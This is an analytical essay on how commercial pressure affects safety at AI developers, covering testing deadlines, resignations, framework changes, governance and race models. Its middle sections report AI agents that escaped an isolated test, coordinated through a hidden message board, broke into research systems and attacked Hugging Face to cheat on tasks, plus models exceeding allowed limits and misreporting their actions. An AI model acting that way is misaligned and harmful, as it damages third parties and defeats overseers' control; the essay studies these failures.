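A deadline mostly takes time from the last steps before it. Suppose a developer plans six weeks of testing before a launch on 1 June, and training overruns by four weeks. Unless someone moves the launch, the testers have two weeks left. They can still run every test by making fewer attempts at each, and the safety report will look much the same. But if a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, testers have a 95% chance of seeing it in 3,000 attempts and only a 26% chance in 300.

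*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk work before the final training run so that less is left for the end. This should help, but tests of the finished model still have to wait until training is over.

### The complaints of 2024 and 2025

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint the same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

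Part of Leike's complaint concerned computing power. In 2023 OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. Leike led the team with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share. Sutskever left OpenAI the same month. At least eight more researchers had left by August, including the cofounder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left.

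People leave companies for many reasons, so a count of resignations is weak evidence about safety. The silence of people who left earlier is even weaker evidence. Until Kokotajlo refused, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep their shares, which were often most of their pay.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, according to one of the newspaper's sources, while some had less than a week for o3. Former employees also objected that OpenAI tested versions of its models that differed from the ones it released. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that the versions were basically identical.

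Both explanations could be true. Software can run tests in an afternoon that once took people weeks. But people need time to look for dangers that nobody has thought of, and automation helps less with that.

These complaints concerned models being prepared for release to customers, but OpenAI's most serious incident, in 2026, mainly involved a model that the company never intended to release.

### How OpenAI missed the warnings before the Hugging Face incident

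In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet. They got out, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the immediate consequences as limited, although Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

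OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out a shared internal service. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. According to the paper, the leaders who handled the outage did not know that agents had been leaving each other messages, or why that mattered.

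By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back online. They broke into Hugging Face's systems over the following days, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, more than seven weeks after its staff saw the first signs. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

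The decision to restart the tests looks like the most important mistake. OpenAI treated the outage as a service fault, which was fairly easy to fix. Nobody with the authority to keep the tests closed seems to have asked why the models were behaving that way. Even after the break-in, OpenAI at first saw the incident primarily as a security issue, and only later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies because their tasks were hard.

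Some of those tasks may have been impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had rewarded models for finishing tasks but had not taught them well enough when to stop.

OpenAI already had monitoring software that could have raised the alarm. The software checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI used it on many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may overstate how well the July system would have performed, because OpenAI has since worked on its monitors and knew what to look for.

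OpenAI had also deliberately left out protections that it gives its customers, because testing a model with the usual safeguards on can hide what it is able to do. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Removing that much protection may be reasonable in a test, but the test then needs much better barriers around it.

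The release rules would not have helped, because a research model did not need a launch review. The rule on safeguards during development did not apply either, because OpenAI did not rate any model Critical until September.

It is less clear whether production pressure played a part. OpenAI mentions no deadline in its account. Staff restarted the tests within days of the outage, but they may have been in a hurry or may have thought they had fixed an ordinary fault. Telling which would require knowing what they were thinking, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

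*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) and *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) both describe several missed chances to act on warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led it to act sooner. Jackson and Ford also cite findings by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

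### New rules for stopping a run

OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas NASA put it on the engineers who wanted to stop a launch.

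At OpenAI, monitoring must now cover all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), by November the company was also monitoring all internal uses that involve tools.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for these controls at 20% during development. With a fixed supply of chips, a research team can therefore do about 17% less work. Teams will often be tempted to exempt runs that seem harmless, but the tests in July presumably seemed harmless too.

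OpenAI says it moved staff to security, safety and alignment after the incident but gives no numbers, so outsiders can't compare the present effort with the one Leike complained about. The 20% for monitoring is used on current models, so it does not fulfill the 20% promise made in 2023.

### What OpenAI delayed or cancelled in 2026

OpenAI also stopped some of its work:

- It quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the research model behind the attack.
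- It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, to strengthen its research systems and test their security.
- On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wanted to do smaller runs first, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models were aligned.
- In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Internal tests had raised concerns about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and reported its actions accurately, as OpenAI confirmed in Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026).

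By 23 October OpenAI was resuming frontier training.

OpenAI kept releasing models despite the pause in training. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company released GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards, and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, soon afterwards. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, called this "breakneck speed".

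The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public evidence that testing at OpenAI can stop a launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). OpenAI had planned to put the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so the cancellation presumably had a commercial cost.

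This decision was easier than some, though, because OpenAI had released the previous Astra only weeks before, and another incident after those of the summer would have been very embarrassing. A harder case would be a finished model with doubtful test results, no recent scandal and a rival's launch due the following week.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed a stricter rule, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear operators have to make. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says the rigour of those industries will be hard to match because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

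### Robinson's case against trial and error

A few days later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in The Atlantic that he had quit. He had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

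Robinson argues that OpenAI succeeded by trial and error, which the company calls iterative deployment. It releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable".

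The expected damage from OpenAI's models could rise even if the company gets better at safety. Suppose that each generation of models can do twice as much damage as the last when something goes wrong. To keep the expected damage constant, OpenAI would have to halve the number of failures with each generation. After four generations, each failure would do 16 times as much damage, so even if the company had cut failures from 16 a year to two, the expected damage would have doubled. Trial and error also stops working once a failure is so severe that nobody gets another try.

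Robinson thinks this point may be near. He cites Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's controlling foundation in September and sits on its safety committee. Christiano had warned of a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson also asks readers to imagine agents that act like ransomware gangs, run nonstop and lock up hospitals' computers.

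A safety staffer who quit OpenAI calls his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but says that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and can't reach the level of care he thinks it needs (Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He says this pace also leaves little time to consider major changes. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, preventing a reactor meltdown or helping a financial system grow without collapsing.

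He adds that OpenAI's defences failed again soon after it strengthened them. An alert went off during a training run, but nothing shut the model down until a person stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. These details appear in a Chinese account of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*.

OpenAI's newer controls address only part of that delay. In November it said it could stop the output of a research run within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But Robinson's two and a half hours started with the alert, not the instruction to stop. If people spent most of that time deciding whether to stop the run, a faster shutdown would have saved very little time. Automatic shutdown would help more, and OpenAI now uses it when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

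Robinson proposes that AI companies borrow the methods of nuclear plants and airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also wants them to develop a science that can establish whether a model will choose safely when nobody is watching, before they build much more capable systems. He doubts that particular rules or new laws will be enough without a change of culture, and he expects the pressure for that change to come from outside the companies.

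### OpenAI's reply and the case for releasing in stages

OpenAI answered that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Company records and press reports support the first claim for August and September 2026. They don't settle whether OpenAI slows down often enough, which Robinson disputes. His account of hurried colleagues is one man's testimony. In its short reply, OpenAI addressed neither that account nor the lack of people from older industries.

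OpenAI could make a better argument for iterative deployment than it does in its reply. Laboratory tests miss problems that appear in real use, so a developer that waits for perfect tests may wait a long time and still be surprised. If it first releases a model to a small group, it can find these problems while few people are exposed.

In one example from July 2026, a model that OpenAI's staff were using for long tasks went beyond what they had allowed. OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it, then tested it by replaying some of the earlier cases. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI gave staff access to the model again. OpenAI argued that failures in real use had helped it build stronger tests, IT Brief UK reported.

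The replay showed that the monitor could catch kinds of failure that OpenAI had already seen, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch new kinds. Releasing in stages protects people only if the first stage is small, and it does not protect them from failures during earlier testing. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, behind barriers it thought were sound.

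Robinson's argument also has a gap, because the aviation industry, which he treats as a model, learned a great deal from crashes, and Reason's advice to learn from near misses is a form of trial and error too. The disagreement is about how much a developer must know before each trial and how bad the worst result could be. OpenAI's approach seems fine for a chatbot that gives silly answers, but Robinson has the stronger case when a model can break into well-protected systems unaided.

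Staff must also feel able to report problems. Just before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules on access. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, replied that the kind of information mattered a great deal. The dismissals have little to do with safety if the three leaked trade secrets, but if they passed on a warning, other employees will probably keep their own warnings to themselves.

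### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that advanced models reached real organisations' systems during evaluations, eWeek reports. According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson writes in the essay that Anthropic had admitted switching off one of its safeguards through a configuration error.

At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). He also described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026). He did not identify any test that Anthropic had skipped or launch that it had rushed, so his letter is weaker evidence than Robinson's essay. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has since delayed some of its training.

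Safety reports allow a more direct comparison, because anyone can check the date. In spring and summer 2025 the four companies handled them quite differently:

| Developer | Model | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | On the day of release |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About three weeks after the first public release |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | None at release |
| xAI | Grok 4 | About six weeks after release |

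Google said that its first release was experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both descriptions may be fair, but each company chose the label for a model on which it owed a report. A late report means that people outside the company could not check the tests while they were deciding whether to use the model. It doesn't prove that the tests were late, since a developer can test a model thoroughly and write up the results slowly.

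Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. In May, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices meet that law and the EU's code of practice. The law should make missing reports rarer, but it will do less to improve the quality of testing, since Robinson oversaw 12 such reports and still thought the company was not careful enough.

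xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has generally published less about its testing than the other three. It has lost senior staff as well, but there is no account of its internal failures to set beside OpenAI's. That makes it hard to rank the companies. OpenAI's record looks bad partly because OpenAI has described it in detail, and a developer that monitored its models less closely, or kept quiet about what it found, could easily look safer.

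## Safety commitments, boards and investors at AI developers

When a tester at an AI developer asks for two more weeks of testing, the request delays a product that has to help pay for computing contracts the company signed long before. Safety frameworks are supposed to allow such delays, and OpenAI and Anthropic also have unusual corporate structures meant to keep investors from overriding safety decisions.

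### Bills that fall due whatever the tests find

Developers reserve chips, data centres and electricity years before they need them. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all of them for computing. It must pay $69.8 billion of this within a year of 30 September and expects to incur nearly half of the total before the end of 2030, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

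Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Its contract payments for the next year are slightly larger than that, and its commitments up to 2030 average roughly $100 billion a year. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing or keep raising money to pay for what it has ordered.

Anthropic isn't close to bankruptcy. About $214 billion of its spending commitments are conditional or can be cancelled, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash at $131 billion. But fixed payments put pressure on managers much as debt does, and Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries at workplaces whose owners had borrowed more. Suppose a bus company leases 100 buses for ten years, expecting to win contracts in towns it doesn't yet serve. The lease costs the same whether a bus is carrying passengers or waiting in the depot for brake repairs,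 so keeping a bus off the road now looks more expensive.

Computing costs can also change a company's results quickly. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although revenue rose by 47%. The main reason was $5 billion of short-term computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.)

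OpenAI has less money to spare. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. It therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

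### Customers who can leave and shareholders who can sell

Many businesses that use AI can move much of their work to another developer's model within days, whereas an airline that dislikes a new Boeing may have to wait years for an Airbus. A late or disappointing AI model therefore costs its developer money quickly. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz thinks one reason is that users disliked several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

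He also reads Anthropic's share prospectus as an admission that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the extreme version of this, in which models build their successors without any human involvement, dangerous for any company to attempt. If both are right, Anthropic's business plan takes the company closer to something its own chief executive considers dangerous.

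Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Analysts now forecast its profits, and Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that only just met such forecasts. Employees who own shares lose money when a delay lowers the share price. The founders have enough votes to ignore complaints from public shareholders, but the company has large bills and may need to sell more shares, which would be expensive if the price were low.

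### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known account of how competition could reduce safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

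A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and wins, the other team's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. It gains nothing by overtaking if *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, so *s* can be no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

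With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader takes 20% of full precautions and the chance of disaster is 80%. If losing matters much less to the teams, so that *e* = 0.25, the leader takes 80% of full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

Extra teams raise the risk because they shrink the typical lead. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1 and *e* = 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Information about capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows a rival is just behind has a stronger reason to hurry. Under the same conditions, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%.

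These percentages depend entirely on the model's assumptions, some of which are doubtful. The model has only one prize, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both sell plenty of software. Its teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't learn from near misses, and no regulator can impose a minimum. Hausman's reactor study suggests that competition need not harm safety where someone can shut down an unsafe plant.

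In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that safety can help a company as well as slow it down. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices help a company recruit and its rivals then copy them. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This is plausible for practices that cost little, but his only evidence is his own experience. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that a company racing to lead on safety is also racing to build superintelligence, and leads others to do both.

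People inside the companies feel the pressure described in the model. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow all developers down together.

If the model is roughly right, a leading developer can be only as cautious as its lead allows. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals do would be one of the first commitments it dropped.

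### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in their frameworks

At the end of 2025, eight of the 12 published safety frameworks had conditions for halting model development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were among the eight. Both companies have rewritten important clauses since the first versions of their frameworks.

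| Clause | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release | 2023: only if the risk left after safeguards is "medium" or lower | 2025: a "High" capability model may be released once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI: development | 2023: only if the risk left after safeguards is "high" or lower | 2025: a "Critical" capability model needs safeguards during development |
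| OpenAI: rivals | 2023: no provision | 2025: may lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic: training | 2025: pause if the required security is not ready | 2026: no promise to pause alone |
| Anthropic: rivals | 2025: may lower safeguards if a rival goes ahead without equivalent ones | 2026: one list of what Anthropic will do alone, another of what the whole industry should do |
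| Anthropic: reporting | 2025: report on models that may have reached a fixed threshold | 2026: regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap |

A 2025 clause allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards if a rival recklessly releases a high-risk system. OpenAI argues that one such release raises the risk to everyone, so its own safeguards then prevent less harm. Before loosening them, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

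The last condition is weak, because almost any safeguards would be stronger than those of a rival that has none. The condition on overall risk is stronger, but OpenAI applies it to one decision at a time. Suppose a reckless release creates a 10% yearly chance of a major attack, and relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would add one percentage point. If five developers reasoned the same way and each added one point, the chance would rise to about 15%. In a 2025 paper, Coggins and colleagues objected to the framework as a whole, arguing that it does not guarantee any particular safety practice and lets OpenAI's chief executive approve the release of very dangerous models.

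Anthropic had put a similar clause in a footnote in October 2024, before OpenAI adopted its own. But Anthropic also promised to pause training if a model was becoming too capable for the security it had in place, until it dropped this promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company could not achieve the highest levels of security without government help.

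The new version still provides for delay, but only if Anthropic has a significant lead and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. This is close to what the race model predicts. Chris Painter of METR warned, also in Time, that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument is also hard to reconcile with the Race to the Top. If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices because recruits and customers care about them, some might also copy a pause. But if rivals copy only the practices that require little sacrifice, the Race to the Top can't do much about the race that worries Kaplan.

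The law may also have played a part. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer that breaks a promise can now face legal trouble, but if it weakens the promise first, it only has to publish the change and a justification. This gives developers a reason to remove promises they might not keep. The timing fits, but whether this influenced Anthropic is a guess.

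### Learning or erosion?

A developer may relax a rule because it has learned that the rule was pointless or because the rule has become expensive. Barkett and colleagues suggest telling these apart by what the revisions follow, which should be new safety information if the developer is learning and competitive events if its commitments are eroding.

The date of a revision to a safety commitment is weak evidence that a rival's release prompted it, because rivals release models so often. If there are 20 notable releases a year, at random times, a revision has about an 81% chance of coming within a month after one of them. The direction of the change and the company's stated reasons are more useful evidence.

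By these standards OpenAI's clause on rivals looks like erosion, or at least permission for it. In February 2025 OpenAI had reported that some of its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. This new safety information was a reason for stricter rules, but the clause allows looser ones in response to a competitor's release. In 2026, however, OpenAI tightened its monitoring and proposed safety cases for training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Those changes look like learning, because they followed safety information and made the rules stricter.

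Anthropic's 2026 revision is harder to classify, but on balance, the removal of the promise to pause is better described as erosion. A developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has a reason for more caution. Anthropic reasoned this way in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Nine months later, it cited the same kind of uncertainty when it dropped the promise, and Kaplan openly gave competitors as his reason. Other parts of the revision may be improvements. The new risk reports should give outsiders more information, and Anthropic may have learned that its thresholds were too vague to use.

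### What OpenAI's foundation can block

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Since October 2025 that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a for-profit company, whose directors it appoints and can remove. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

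This is formally a veto, and it is stronger than any power Boeing's authorized representatives had. But the committee relies largely on OpenAI's staff to learn of problems. The power to stop a release also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. When the structure took effect, the two boards had nearly the same members, which made it less likely that one would overrule the other.

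OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it could not run the company without its staff and investors. The board dismissed him on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, probably for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Employees were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

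### What Anthropic's trust can block

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it doesn't require them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over whether directors have balanced these interests, so members of the public can't sue if they think Anthropic is taking too many risks.

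Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Those directors could dismiss the chief executive or refuse to approve a plan. The trust has no general shareholder vote, so it can't block a merger that way, and it has no direct veto over a training run or a release. To stop a launch, the trustees would have to persuade or replace their directors, perhaps within days.

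The trust's majority has been weaker in practice than on paper. In early October 2026 the trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was empty. If its three directors had disagreed with the other three, Amodei would have won, because as chief executive he could break a tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the trust agreement is secret, so outsiders don't know how the trust can be dissolved.

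Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a company that holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The special share insulates the founders from market forces, according to a Reuters story republished as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). It lets Amodei accept lower profits without fear of a shareholder revolt. It would protect him equally well if he sped up against shareholders' wishes.

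### The November statement and the six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed about the incentives but argued that Amodei's company should not set the pace, because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

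On 18 November, shortly before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise Anthropic dropped in February. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

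The number of signatures is evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but not that their distrust is justified. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and probably signed for different reasons. The specific charges are better evidence. Anthropic did drop the promise, and Mowshowitz found the plan for self-improving AI in Anthropic's prospectus. But neither charge shows that Anthropic is less safe than OpenAI, which also wants to automate AI research and has its own clause on rivals.

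Twelve days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company needed the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

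Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

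Both descriptions can be accurate. Anthropic starts one training run six weeks late, but its other research continues, so it can begin the run with better methods and make up most of the lost time. Lifland expects a longer delay from the 14-day wait, which could push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Because they used the same model, their result doesn't independently support Lifland's, and the model depends on many guesses about how AI will speed up research. Even so, all of these delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had written about gaining in a September piece. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how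 much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day offer was so inadequate it nearly left him speechless.

If Anthropic uses the six-week delay to make its model weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it doesn't change when dangerous AI arrives, which was not its main purpose. Outsiders can't yet check whether Anthropic has done so, because they don't know what standard of security and alignment the next model has to meet. Anthropic and five other companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December, and those auditors might be able to check.

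The delay counts against Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus a month earlier, that Anthropic will slow down only if everyone else does. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares had recently fallen below their initial price of $83, but they were up about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and Anthropic had not yet lost any customers to the delay because its current products stayed on sale.

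The delay was also voluntary. Under the framework in force before February, Anthropic would have had to pause if its security was inadequate. Now its leaders can decide to pause and change their minds later. January will be a better test if the new safeguards are not ready and a rival has just released a stronger model.

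## How far the comparisons with past disasters hold

People who want AI developers to slow down often point to *Challenger* or the 737 MAX. Their argument has three premises:

1. Before several well-known disasters, pressure to deliver gradually weakened the safeguards of competent, well-meaning organisations.
2. The same thing is happening at AI developers.
3. Organisations in this condition usually have a disaster unless something changes.

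If all three premises are true, AI developers are probably heading for a disaster. The records of the space shuttle and the 737 MAX support the first premise fairly well, but the other two are harder to establish.

### Four mechanisms from three disasters

Barkett and colleagues published the fullest recent version of the argument in September 2026. They find four mechanisms in the histories of *Challenger*, the MAX and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and look for the same mechanisms at AI developers.

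| Mechanism | Past case | At AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | *Challenger*: engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Rivalry between companies, and between the US and China, makes safety work look like a delay |
| False assurance from past success | *Challenger*: each safe flight made the next easier to approve | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as evidence of safety |
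| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island: knowledge of faults never reached the people who could act on it | Researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | 737 MAX: the FAA came to trust Boeing instead of checking its work | Developers write, run and enforce their own tests |

"Structural secrecy" is Vaughan's term for how divided work and long reporting lines keep information from people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything.

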